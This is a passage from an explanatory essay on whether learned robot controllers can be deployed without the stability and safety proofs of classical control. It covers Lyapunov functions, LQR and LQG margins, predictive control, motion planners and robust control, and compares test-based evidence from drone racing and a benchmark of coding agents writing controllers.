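# Deploying learned robot controllers without the guarantees of classical control

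## Robot controllers and what a guarantee is

A robot controller, also called a policy, is the rule that turns what a robot senses into commands for its motors. For decades engineers have derived controllers from equations for how the machine moves, which let them prove, for example, that a drone will level out after a gust or that an arm will stop short of a fence. Many newer robots instead run on neural networks, which developers train by trial and error in simulation or on recordings of people doing the task. Robots with these learned policies now walk, fly, drive and handle objects in commercial use, but most of the policies come with no such proof. The people who build, study and approve robots disagree about whether that is acceptable.

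### The feedback loop

The cart-pole, a standard teaching machine, is simple enough to illustrate the dispute. A motor pushes a cart left or right along a short track, and a pole swings from a hinge on the cart. The task is to swing the pole up and balance it there without running the cart off the end. Balancing a Segway is much the same problem. In this example, the only sensor is a camera beside the track.

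Many times a second the machine goes round a loop. The camera takes a picture, the controller computes a force, the motor applies it, the cart and pole move, and the camera takes the next picture. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial published in October, write the loop in essentially this form:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

y(k) = h(x(k), v(k))

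u(k) = π(y(k))

The number k counts the steps. The state x(k) is the true condition of the machine, which for a cart-pole consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. The input u(k) is the force from the motor. The disturbance w(k) is whatever else acts on the machine, such as a draught or a sticky patch on the track. The function f gives the next state from the current state, the input and the disturbance. The observation y(k) is the camera picture, the function h describes how a state produces a picture, and v(k) is the noise in it. The last line is the policy, π, which is the part the engineer can choose.

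An observation may not capture the full state. A single picture shows the pole's angle but not how fast it is turning, so a working policy needs several recent pictures or an estimate built up from them. Observations miss more of the state when a robot handles objects, because the state then includes the robot's surroundings. Lecture slides from MIT (2025) point out that the system being controlled is the robot arm together with its environment, and that no sensor directly measures where every mug on the counter is.

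The usual design splits the policy into perception, planning and control, which run in sequence. Perception estimates the state from images. Planning computes a course from that state to the goal. For a cart-pole with a weak motor, the course is several swings, each higher than the last, until the pole goes over the top. Control computes the force needed at each step to keep the machine on course. Separate teams can build and test the three parts, and when the pole falls, an engineer can check which part was at fault.

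An end-to-end policy merges the chain into one network that turns images into forces. One current form is the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study on an industrial arm, describes an image encoder, a language-model backbone and a decoder for the motor signals, all trained jointly. It also notes that the internal decision process is harder to inspect than in a modular system. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, states that state-of-the-art robot control has already shifted from analytical controllers to end-to-end models. In practice, the learned systems keep some of the old layering. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) gives the example of Figure AI's Helix, in which a slow vision-language model steers a faster network that runs at 200 cycles a second.

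### How engineers obtain a policy

The designer of a classical controller usually starts from f. The form of the equations comes from physics, and quantities such as the pole's length and weight come from measurements on the real machine, a step called system identification. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) covers the common designs. A PID controller adds up three terms, for the present error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing. Its formula contains no model, and practitioners often tune it by rule of thumb, but proving anything about its behaviour requires a model. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is optimal when the equations are linear and the cost is quadratic. A swinging pole's equations are not linear, so engineers use a linear approximation near the upright position, and the optimality result holds only near there. Model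 predictive control (MPC) solves an optimisation problem at every step. It predicts some way ahead, finds the lowest-cost sequence of forces that respects limits such as the track's length, applies the first force and starts again.

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward instead of the equations. In the cart-pole example of Schoellig and colleagues, the reward is high when the pole is upright, the cart is near the middle and the pole is turning slowly. A network estimates the total future reward for each of three actions (push left, push right, do nothing), and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. During training, the algorithm sometimes picks an action at random to discover better ones, and it uses the results to correct its estimates. Performance can get worse for a while before it improves. The aim is to maximise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting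 for less. These "model-free" methods learn from samples of what happened and don't use an explicit f. They need many samples, so developers commonly train the network in a simulator, often varying the simulated physics at random (domain randomisation), and then copy the network to the robot.

Imitation learning needs an expert to copy. In behaviour cloning, its simplest version, a person drives the cart with a joystick while a computer records pairs of observation and action, and developers then train a network to predict the action from the observation. The expert can also be a machine, such as an MPC that is too slow for the robot's own computer but can generate examples in advance for a faster network to copy. Vision-language-action models apply the same idea on a far larger scale, learning a probability distribution over the next several actions given the current observation and an instruction.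 The π0 family of these models is a common starting point. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry to a simulated housework competition that builds on π0.5 and routes 14 tasks to an agent based on OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra. The agent solved some tasks that the learned policy could not.

### The form of a guarantee

A guarantee is a theorem that, under stated assumptions, a property holds for every starting state in a given set and every disturbance within a given bound. Three properties matter most for robots.

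Stability concerns where the system settles. The upright position is stable if a pole that starts near it stays near it, and asymptotically stable if the pole also comes to rest there. With disturbances the promise has to be weaker. Schoellig and colleagues state it as input-to-state stability:

‖x(k) − x̄‖ ≤ β(‖x(0) − x̄‖, k) + γ(largest disturbance so far)

The left side is the distance between the state and the target x̄. The term β grows with the initial distance and shrinks to zero over time. The term γ grows with the strongest push and is zero when there is none. A draught may therefore keep the pole trembling, but only within a range that the engineer can calculate. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls as the system runs.

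Staying out of forbidden states is a separate property. A controller could bring the pole upright every time and still run the cart off the track. Checking the limit at each moment does not prevent this, because a cart at full speed just short of the end is still on the track, but the motor cannot stop it in time. Control theorists therefore look for a forward invariant set, which is a set of states that no motion starting inside it ever leaves. If the whole set lies within the limits, a robot that starts in it never breaks them.

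A complete planner is guaranteed to return a path if one exists and to report that there is none otherwise. Many planners for robots with several joints use random sampling, which guarantees only that if a path with some clearance exists, the probability of finding it approaches one as the number of samples grows. These planners may run forever if there is no solution. Both guarantees apply only to the map the planner receives, so the path can still be blocked in the room if perception missed an obstacle.

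A guarantee depends heavily on its assumptions. In the tutorial's notation, w includes the error in the engineer's own model as well as outside pushes, so a bound on w also assumes a limit on the model's error. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, doubts that the standard assumptions suit robots that handle objects. *Robotic Manipulation* (Tedrake, 2020) explains that robust control typically assumes nearly smooth motion and uncertainty of a simple shape, whereas a robot hand makes and breaks contact abruptly, under changing light, with unknown numbers of objects of unknown geometry. Aviation has a similar difficulty. In *Deployable Robotics (Part II)*, Tedrake quotes a European safety study of ACAS II, the system that warns airliners of a mid-air collision. The study first computed the risk assuming perfect surveillance and ideal pilot responses, then added estimated probabilities for everything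 else.

Unlike a theorem, a measured success rate estimates an average over the starts and disturbances that happened to occur in the trials. If a learned policy balances the pole in 990 trials out of 1,000, all ten failures may have come from starts near the end of the track, where the policy might fail every time, and the average would not show this. A theorem covering those starts would rule that out. However, trials on the real machine include its friction, its camera delay and whatever else the engineer left out of f, so the count does not depend on any assumption about the model.

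### What learned controllers offer

Schoellig and colleagues compare families of learning methods by the guarantees available for each. The table condenses six of their entries, which they call representative and not exhaustive. "Constraint satisfaction" is their term for staying out of forbidden states.

| Method | What it learns | Guarantees listed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Coefficients of a model of the motion | Robust stability; robust or probabilistic constraint satisfaction |
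| Gaussian processes | A probability distribution over possible models | Probabilistic constraint satisfaction; stability and worst-case safety under further conditions |
| Bayesian optimisation | A few settings of an existing controller | Those of the controller's structure; safe tuning |
| Imitation learning and approximate MPC | A policy from an expert's examples, or the expert's reward | Constraint satisfaction despite copying errors, through safety margins or correction of the output |
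| Model-based reinforcement learning | A model, and a policy or estimates of future reward | Safety through added devices such as Lyapunov functions and safety filters |
| Model-free reinforcement learning | A policy, or estimates of future reward | "None intrinsic" |

The last entry follows from how the method works. Training raises the expected reward, which is an average, so a policy can score well and still fail from particular states. The method also doesn't produce a model about which anyone could state a theorem. The word "intrinsic" doesn't exclude a guarantee from outside, which could come from a later proof about the finished network or from a separate component that corrects its commands.

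The entry for imitation learning fits best when the expert is a model predictive controller (MPC), because an MPC's limits are written down and engineers can measure how far the copy departs from the original. A network trained on people's demonstrations of household chores has no such list of limits, so the entry probably doesn't cover that case.

### Verification, validation and the word "certify"

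Even a complete proof shows only that a robot meets a stated requirement, not that the requirement was the right one. Engineers call the first check verification and the second validation. NASA's systems engineering handbook phrases them as the questions "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?" Proving that the cart never leaves the track is verification, and so is testing the same requirement. If the owner wanted the cart to carry a glass of water, and it stays on the track but spills the water, the design has passed verification and failed validation.

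Usage is less consistent than that. The 2017 book chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)* points out that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, defines validation as showing that a system meets its safety requirements specification, which many engineers would call verification. The chapter also finds no standard term for software that meets its specification but acts inappropriately in circumstances the specification does not cover. This may well be the most likely kind of failure for a robot in someone's kitchen.

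"Certify" is a more confusing word, because a robot can have one kind of certificate and lack the others. In mathematics, a certificate is an object that proves a property. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys functions that serve as certificates. If such a function satisfies certain inequalities at every state in a region, then the modelled system is stable or safe, depending on the type of function.

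The ISO/IEC standard *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines certification as a statement by an independent third party that an object has been shown to fulfil specified requirements. The evidence can come from tests or inspections and need not include a theorem. If the maker issues the statement, the standard calls it a "declaration". American vehicle law uses "certify" for the maker's statement too. According to a notice from NHTSA (2020), the federal road-safety agency, manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles comply with the federal standards.

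People also speak loosely of certifying a system when a company decides that its own product is ready for release. The robotaxi company Waymo has described how it makes this decision. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria without numerical targets, including cybersecurity, predicted collision rates and compliance with traffic rules. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) names an internal steering committee and safety board that take part in the approval. Other firms seem no closer to a common threshold, since *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found no generally effective way to decide when a driving system is safe enough.

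### Three positions

People disagree about what evidence should be required before deploying a learned policy. Some hold that a robot able to injure people should not run a policy until someone has proved that the policy is stable and keeps the robot out of forbidden states. Others hold that extensive testing, in simulation and on the real robot, can justify deployment without a proof, as part of a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable. A third group accepts an unproven policy if a safety layer, a simple component with its own proof, overrides or corrects it whenever the robot nears a limit.

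## The case for requiring proofs

People who want a proof before deployment argue first that it covers cases tests miss. A test run covers one starting state and one sequence of disturbances, whereas a proof covers all those within its stated bounds, including combinations nobody thought to try. This difference matters most where failures are rare and can kill. Developers may then test for a long time without seeing a failure and still know little about how often the robot will fail.

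Wei, Ali and colleagues (2026) explain in *ControlHarbor*, a benchmark of controller design, that if a controller passes all of n independent trials, an engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure probability is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After five passes that bound is still 45%, and after forty it is 7.2%. By the same formula, a bound of one in a billion requires about three billion trials without a failure.

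In *What We've Learned to Control*, Benjamin Recht (2020), who works on machine learning and control, mentions a failure rate on the order of one in a billion for safe autonomous systems, after hearing a survey of reliability standards in aerospace. He contrasts that rate with an image classifier that was right 88.5% of the time, a stunning result in its own field but no guide to building something about a hundred million times more reliable. He asks how engineers could reach such rates and what testing protocols could confirm them, but he doesn't demand proofs, so he supports the premise of this position more than its conclusion.

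Among current researchers, Schoellig and colleagues come close to this position, though they do not say that a robot without a proof should stay switched off. They write that it is often hard to meet strict safety and reliability requirements with purely data-driven models, and they want control theory built into the learning method to preserve stability and constraint satisfaction. Military aviation has had an actual requirement of this kind for decades. *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980) quotes the American specification for piloted aircraft, which requires flight controllers to have certain stability margins. The margins are meant to cover errors in the model, wear, and mistakes by maintenance crews.

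### A proof for one equation

A machine whose state is a single number is enough to show what such a proof involves. Let x be the distance from the target, u the motor command, and w the disturbance:

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + b·u(k) + w(k)

u(k) = −0.7x(k)

Without control, the machine drifts 20% further from the target at every step. The number b is the strength of the motor, and the engineer's model has b = 1. Substituting the second line into the first gives x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k), so without disturbances the distance halves at each step. Let V = x², the squared distance from the target. V then falls by 75% at each step, to 0.25x². The algebra is the same for every x, so this proves stability for all of the infinitely many starting states.

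The same algebra shows how wrong the model can be before the controller fails. For a general b, each step multiplies x by 1.2 − 0.7b, so x shrinks as long as this factor is between −1 and 1, which holds for b between about 0.29 and 3.14. The controller therefore still brings x to zero if the motor has a third of its expected strength, or three times as much.

Disturbances add a floor. If w never exceeds 0.1 in size and b = 1, then

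|x(k)| ≤ 0.5^k·|x(0)| + 0.2

The first term decays to zero, so in the long run x is within 0.2 of the target. A machine that starts within 0.2 stays there, because half of 0.2, plus 0.1, is 0.2.

Weak motors and disturbances together do more harm than either alone. With b = 0.3 the factor is 0.99, so the loop is still stable, but the long-run bound rises from 0.2 to 10, which a proof of stability alone would not show.

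Real motors also have a maximum force. Suppose u cannot exceed 0.7 in size. For x above 1, the motor pushes as hard as it can, and without disturbances the next state is 1.2x − 0.7, which is smaller than x only if x is below 3.5. Beyond 3.5, the machine never returns to its target. The starting states from which a system settles at its target are called its region of attraction, which here runs from −3.5 to 3.5. A tester who tried a thousand starting states between −3 and 3 would record a thousand successes and not discover that the controller fails beyond 3.5.

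### Lyapunov's theorem

The theorem of Aleksandr Lyapunov, a Russian mathematician of the 1890s, generalises the argument about x² to any number of states. In the form that Schoellig and colleagues use, the engineer needs a function V defined around the target x̄ that satisfies two conditions:

α₁(‖x − x̄‖) ≤ V(x) ≤ α₂(‖x − x̄‖)

V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) ≤ −α₃(‖x(k) − x̄‖)

Each α is a function that is zero at zero and grows without limit. The first condition relates V to the distance from the target, so V can be zero only at the target. The second makes V fall at every step by an amount that depends on that distance. If both hold throughout a neighbourhood of the target, the target is asymptotically stable. If V is only guaranteed not to rise, the target is stable, but the system may circle it without reaching it.

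The theorem lets an engineer prove stability by checking a one-step inequality at every state, without working out where the machine will be in a thousand steps. With disturbances, the inequality allows V to rise by up to σ(‖w‖), a term that depends on the size of the disturbance, and the conclusion becomes the input-to-state stability defined earlier. In the example, V changes by at most −0.5x² + 2w² at each step. When w is 0.1, this bound is negative whenever x is more than 0.2 from the target, which recovers the floor. Barrier functions use a similar one-step test to prove that the state stays inside a set.

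The theorem holds however the engineer obtained the policy, so it applies to neural networks too, although checking the inequality for them is much harder. It does not give a method for finding V, but for some machines a computer can search for one. Tedrake's group wanted a small fixed-wing aircraft to land on a perch like a bird, a manoeuvre in which the wings stall. Tedrake explains in *Deployable Robotics (Part I)* that polynomial equations describe the stalled flight well. The group could therefore look for invariant sets with sums-of-squares optimisation, which uses the fact that a polynomial written as a sum of squares is never negative. A robust version of this optimisation method lets the wind vary within a bounded set.

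### The margins of LQR

Some design methods guarantee a tolerance for error, so the engineer doesn't have to prove it for each new design. The best known is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). Engineers measure this tolerance by the gain margin and the phase margin. The gain margin is how much stronger or weaker the machine's response to a command can be than the model predicts before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is how much extra lag, as a fraction of one oscillation, the loop can have before it becomes unstable.

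For an LQR in continuous time, the response can be anything above half its modelled strength, with no upper limit. Alternatively, the lag can grow by up to 60 degrees, a sixth of an oscillation. *Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR*, a set of online course notes, derives both from an inequality due to Rudolf Kalman:

|1 + L(jω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency ω

Here L(jω) is a complex number that gives the size and delay of a sine wave of frequency ω after one trip round the loop. The loop is on the edge of instability when L equals −1, and the inequality keeps L at least one unit away from that point. On the real line this rules out everything between −2 and 0. The lower limit on strength follows because a value of −2 would have to halve to reach −1. No increase in strength can move an allowed value onto −1. The limit on lag follows because a point one unit from zero and at least one unit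 from −1 must be at least 60 degrees round the circle from −1. The nearest such point forms an equilateral triangle with zero and −1.

According to Lehtomaki and colleagues, the theorem requires the controller to measure every state and the cost function to weigh each motor's effort separately, without cross-terms. In an example with cross-terms, the gain margin can shrink almost to nothing. When both conditions hold, the theorem covers simultaneous changes in the strength of all the motors, or in the lag of all of them, but not both kinds of change together.

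Sampling also weakens the result. The rule u = −0.7x is itself an LQR, since it minimises the sum of 0.56x² + u² when b = 1, but it becomes unstable at 3.14 times the modelled strength. A controller that acts once per step can overshoot before its next correction. Postlethwaite (2000), in an email headed *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*, notes that the sampled margins approach the continuous ones as sampling gets faster.

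### Keeping predictive control out of dead ends

Model predictive control (MPC) can handle limits that LQR ignores, but its optimisation problem can become unsolvable. For example, a controller that plans three steps ahead may steer a cart into a state from which no sequence of forces keeps it on the track, leaving the controller with no valid command to send. Recursive feasibility rules this out by guaranteeing that if the problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step.

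The usual way to guarantee that a valid plan will exist at the next step, which *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) follows, is to require every plan to end in a terminal set, a region where some known controller can keep the machine indefinitely without breaking a limit. Suppose the current plan has ten moves and ends in the terminal set. After the robot makes the first move, the other nine are still valid, and the known controller can supply a tenth that keeps the end of the plan inside the set. A full plan therefore exists whether or not the optimiser finds a better one. To prove stability too, engineers add a terminal cost that, under the known controller, falls at each step by at least the cost of that step. The total cost of the best plan then decreases as the robot moves and serves as a Lyapunov function.

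All of this assumes that the machine goes exactly where the model predicts. Robust MPC drops that assumption by planning to tighter limits than the real ones. In the one-number example, suppose the limits on x and u are both 1. The planner chooses commands v for an imaginary machine z that has no disturbances. The real command is v − 0.7(x − z), which pulls the real machine towards the imaginary one. The gap between them follows the equation already solved, so if it starts at zero it never exceeds 0.2, and correcting it uses at most 0.14 of the motor's force. If the planner keeps z within 0.8 and v within 0.86, the real machine stays within both limits for any disturbance within its bound. The ten-move argument applies to z without change.

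Terminal sets are awkward to design, and a small one limits the states from which the controller can start. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do without them. The controller extends its plan by some further steps and multiplies the cost of that tail by a weight. The paper assumes that, near the target, the optimal cost of a long enough tail falls at each step by at least a fixed fraction of that step's cost. It then proves that the controller stays within its limits and settles when started anywhere in a region that grows with the weight. With a large enough weight, the region includes any state from which the machine can reach a chosen neighbourhood of the target within the planning horizon. This method takes less design work than a terminal set, but the theorem assumes a model without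 disturbances.

### What planners guarantee

Planning has a different kind of theorem, about finding a path on a given map. A* searches a graph, a set of points joined by links with costs. At each step it extends the route with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated cost remaining. On any finite graph with no negative costs, A* is complete, meaning that it finds a route if one exists. That route is also the lowest-cost one if the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost. For versions that never reconsider a point, the estimate must also never drop by more than the cost of the link just crossed. Straight-line distance meets both conditions when the cost is length. However, these guarantees apply only to the graph. If an engineer divides a room into cells 20 cm wide, A* can correctly report that the grid has no route even though the robot could have squeezed through a gap between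 cells.

Grids become unmanageable for an arm with seven joints, so planners for such robots usually sample at random. A rapidly exploring random tree (RRT) starts from the robot's present configuration. It repeatedly picks a random configuration, finds the nearest point already in the tree, and takes a short step from there towards the random one, keeping the step if the robot would hit nothing. RRT is probabilistically complete, a weaker guarantee which means that if a path exists, the chance of missing it falls towards zero as the planner takes more samples. The usual proof assumes that the sampling reaches all of the space and that the robot can follow the short steps. The second assumption needs a separate argument for a car or an aeroplane. How quickly the chance of missing a path falls depends on the width of the tightest gap, which the engineer doesn't know beforehand.

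RRT tends to return jagged, roundabout paths. Sertac Karaman and Emilio Frazzoli proved in 2011 that more samples do not fix this, because the quality of RRT's path almost surely fails to converge to the optimum. Their variant, RRT*, connects each new point through whichever neighbour gives the best route, then reroutes the other neighbours through the new point where that improves their paths. RRT* is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the quality of its best path converges to the optimum with probability one. This again assumes some clearance around near-optimal paths, and a neighbourhood that shrinks slowly enough as the tree fills in. In 2020 Kiril Solovey and colleagues, including Frazzoli, found a gap in the original proof and repaired it by using a somewhat larger neighbourhood. The error had stood for nine years in one of the most cited results in the field, so published proofs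 can be wrong too. The theorem also applies only in the limit of infinitely many samples, so it guarantees nothing about the path of a robot that must move within a tenth of a second.

### The model and the machine

The main objection to requiring proofs is that every theorem above is about equations or a map, not the physical machine that can injure people. Lehtomaki and colleagues, who were proving such theorems themselves, concede that a model is a fair approximation only for a certain range of inputs, and that outside that range the machine may behave very differently. Modellers rarely state the range because nothing requires them to. Their work grew out of a study for the depth-keeping controller of the Trident submarine. When one of the submarine's two actuators reached its maximum force, the closed loop became unstable. LQR tolerates the loss of up to half of an actuator's strength,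 but an actuator at its limit can lose more than that.

John Doyle supplied the most famous example. LQR needs every state, but few machines measure them all, so engineers add a Kalman filter to estimate them from noisy sensors. The combination, called LQG, is optimal for linear equations with Gaussian noise, and many hoped it would keep some of LQR's margins. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG has no guaranteed margins.

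His counterexample has two states, one motor and one sensor. The designer chooses two numbers, q for how heavily to penalise errors and σ for how strong a disturbance to expect. From these Doyle computes f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If the motor's true strength is m times the modelled one, the loop can be stable only if

1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df)

With q and σ both at 60, d and f are both 10, and m must lie between 0.92 and 1.01 for the machine to be stable. A motor more than 1% stronger than the model therefore makes it unstable. Larger q and σ narrow the range further, and even the smallest values allow the motor to be only about 6% stronger than the model. The optimality theorem for LQG is still correct, but it doesn't cover errors in the model. Doyle concluded that designers must check the margins of each design, and he suggested that designing the filter as if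 there were extra noise might help.

LQR's linear approximation around one state is also a poor guide when the robot is about to make or lose contact, because the equations change abruptly right next to that state. Before a robot's finger touches a mug, pushing has no effect on the mug, so in the one-number example b is zero. When the finger touches the mug, b jumps to some positive value, and it may drop again if the finger slips. Zero lies outside the range from 0.29 to 3.14, so x grows by 20% a step while contact is lost. Starting from 0.2, x takes sixteen such steps to pass 3.5, beyond which the motor with limited force can't bring it back. Friction has a similar threshold, because an object that sticks to the table doesn't move until the push exceeds a certain force.

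MPC can plan through contacts in principle, but according to the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), contact constraints take the problem out of the class that standard solvers handle well. The textbook also says that disturbances, estimation errors, changing constraints and optimisations that run out of time need reasoning beyond the basic theory.

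Many predictive controllers run without meeting the conditions of their own theorems, which is a more embarrassing gap for defenders of proofs. *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (2023) reports that many implementations lack properly designed terminal sets and costs because the design is complicated, especially for large systems. The standard method also needs a linear approximation that some controller can stabilise, which a car lacks because it can't move sideways. A terminal constraint that doesn't account for model errors can also leave the optimiser with no solution.

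In a simulation in *Robust MPC with Zone Tracking* (2023), a controller that planned three steps ahead without a terminal set still reached its target, but it badly violated a hard limit on the way and took far longer to settle. Engineers who omit the terminal set usually rely on trials to check that the controller works, much as developers of a learned policy do, although they also have a model to inspect when something goes wrong.

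### The reply from robust control

Control theorists responded to Doyle's counterexample with robust control, which proves guarantees for a whole set of machines at once. In the one-number example, an engineer who knows the motor's strength only to within 50% can consider every b from 0.5 to 1.5. The factor multiplying x then lies between 0.15 and 0.85, so V = x² falls by at least 27% a step for every machine in the set, even if b changes at each step. Covering the wider set loosens the bound on the effect of disturbances from 0.2 to about 0.67.

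For larger systems the main tool is the H-infinity norm, the greatest factor by which a system can amplify the energy of an incoming signal. If the feedback loop amplifies the model's error too little for the error to sustain itself, the error cannot destabilise the machine. Earlier theory had shown that such a condition is sufficient. Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, stresses that robust control also showed it to be necessary for a particular set of errors, so a design that fails the test would go unstable on some machine in the set. By then he considered the LQR margins "of no practical value". He doesn't give his reasons there, but one clear reason is that the margins cover little beyond changes in the motors' strength or lag, and real errors come in other forms.

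Lehtomaki and colleagues give an example that supports requiring proofs. A machine has two motors, and the second also pushes strongly on the part that the first controls. When an engineer varies one motor's strength at a time, as the military specification prescribed, each loop appears to tolerate an unlimited increase. Yet if about 8% of the first motor's command leaks into the second with the wrong sign, the machine becomes unstable. Their calculation reveals this weakness because it covers all small errors at once, whereas tests that varied one thing at a time would have missed it.

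Robust control can also prove that a specification is impossible to meet. *Robust Control* (Seiler, 2019) lists such fundamental limits as one of the field's three pillars. In the one-number example, no single fixed gain can stabilise two motors if one is more than eleven times as strong as the other. Testers might spend months tuning the gain before they suspected that no value would work.

The proof now holds for every machine in the set, but somebody still has to show, through measurements and tests, that the real machine belongs to it. This is much easier than showing that a model is exact. For aircraft, motors and drones, engineers can often do it well, because they know the equations and can measure how far the numbers in them vary. It is harder for household robots, because their models must also include the unknown objects and changing light that make Tedrake doubt the standard assumptions.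 Tedrake adds that with a camera in the loop, the model of the sensor is a photorealistic rendering engine. Nobody knows how to describe all of that as a bounded set and then prove something useful about it. The one-number proof also assumed that the controller receives the exact value of x.

### What classical design costs

Another reason not to require proofs is that they are expensive, since each new machine needs someone who can derive a model, choose a method and tune it. Recht calls the literature on robust control "rather encrypted", but he doubts that learning is a cheaper way to get good performance. He describes two robots built to catch a ball in a cup. DeepMind's used reinforcement learning, two cameras and a cup the size of a wastepaper basket, and trained for three days on the physical robot. Francesco Borrelli's used MPC, one camera and simple Newtonian physics, and caught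 the ball in the standard toy. However, the demonstrations were by different teams, and Recht doesn't report how long Borrelli's team spent on theirs.

ControlHarbor has better evidence on how long the design work takes. Wei and colleagues gave coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, one hour to design a controller for a simulated machine. The controller had to be a single Python file with no neural network. A separate program graded it on random starts the agent had not seen. The benchmark has 44 tasks on 13 machines, and the agents ran on Anthropic's models Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5. Of 330 sessions, 215 passed. The median session took about half an hour with Opus and Fable and 52 minutes with Sonnet.

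For simple machines, the agents wrote the controllers a textbook would recommend. To swing up a pendulum, alone or on a cart with a short track, the controllers pumped energy into the swing and then caught the pendulum with an LQR. All twelve sessions passed. Walking was harder. The table compares the agents' controllers with neural policies that Wei and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning with domain randomisation. They trained two policies for the humanoid, and "passes" there means that at least one of the two passed.

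| Simulated robot and test | Agent sessions that passed | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper, slow, four changes to the physics | 6 of 9 | Fails |
| Two-legged walker, slow, four changes | 9 of 9 | Passes |
| Humanoid, slow, four changes | 6 of 9 | Passes |
| Humanoid, faster and with a high reward, five changes | 2 of 9 | Fails |
| Humanoid, pushes of 100 newtons | 0 of 9 | Passes |
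| Humanoid, pushes with changed physics, noise and delay | 0 of 9 | Fails |

The two successes in the fourth row used SIMBICON, a design from 2007 that steps through a short cycle of poses and shifts the swinging leg according to the robot's balance. The agents produced robust controllers only when the task required robustness. In a separate task that required only speed and reward, three humanoid controllers passed, but all three fell when Wei and colleagues weakened the motors by 20%. None of the fourteen attempts at MPC on the walking robots passed, because each took too long to compute. Starting from a controller that had passed an easier task raised the passes on the fast humanoid task from two of ten to seven of nine.

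These results weaken the argument that requiring proofs takes too much work, at least for writing and tuning a controller when a simulator already exists. They don't show that proofs themselves now take less work, because no task required one and the grader checked none. The grader's only certificate, for a line of vehicles following one another, was a test at a range of frequencies. In 42 of the 115 failed sessions, the agent's last check showed a success rate of at least 90% on the five starts it could see, but the controller then failed on the forty hidden ones. Defenders of proofs object to small samples for this reason.

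For the simple machines, the agents' designs have textbook guarantees for the idealised model. Wei and colleagues point out that stability theorems for walking robots cover only particular gaits on simplified models, and that none covers SIMBICON or the other walking controllers that the agents wrote. A rule requiring a proof of stability would exclude these hand-written controllers along with the neural ones.

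## The case for relying on tests

Supporters of testing think a rule that in effect requires proofs would keep out the best controllers available. They argue that learned policies already do things no proven controller has done, and that nobody has proofs for the hardest tasks. They add that perceiving the world is a bigger problem than controlling the robot, and the proofs mostly leave perception out. The record of learned policies is clearest in drone racing, where researchers have flown both kinds of controller on the same track.

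### Drone racing

Racing drones have four rotors and fly through a series of gates at up to about 100 km/h. Human pilots steer using video from an onboard camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes an autonomous drone, Swift, that raced against three human champions on a 75-metre indoor track. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than any pilot's. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower.

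Swift estimated its state from a camera and motion sensors, and a small network trained in simulation turned the estimate into commands. It reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for an expert pilot, so part of its advantage was faster reactions. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested planners combined with model predictive control (MPC). With simplified physics and perfect knowledge of the state, these planners matched or beat Swift, but their performance "collapses when their assumptions are violated".

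In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause of that difference by comparing a learned policy with two classical methods. In trajectory tracking, a computer spends hours working out the fastest possible flight, which an MPC then follows. In contouring control, an MPC maximises progress along a path while staying close to it, and adjusts the timing during the flight. The team designed all three controllers on the same simple model of the drone, then tested them on a more realistic model and on a real drone. The table gives the success rate and average lap time.

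| Drone | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 44%, 4.92 s | 76%, 5.03 s | 100%, 5.14 s |
| Realistic model | 0% | 20%, 5.34 s | 100%, 5.26 s |
| Real drone | 0% | 50%, 5.54 s | 85%, 5.35 s |

Trajectory tracking was the fastest method when its model was accurate, but it was useless otherwise. The fastest flight uses full motor power throughout, which leaves none for correcting a deviation. An earlier team had avoided this by planning with less thrust than the drone could deliver, and their controller succeeded on every flight, with a lap time of 6.12 seconds. Classical control can therefore fly the track, and the comparison shows only that learning does better at the limit of what the drone can do. Someone who cared more about finishing than about speed would choose the slower classical controller over the learned policy, which failed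 on 15% of its flights. On a more powerful drone, however, the learned approach completed all fifteen laps and reached 108 km/h.

Song and colleagues found that the policy's advantage came from its goal. When they trained a network to follow the precomputed trajectory, it followed less accurately than MPC did, and both failed on the realistic model. They then trained with the same algorithm on a different reward:

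r(k) = ‖g − p(k−1)‖ − ‖g − p(k)‖ − 0.01‖ω(k)‖

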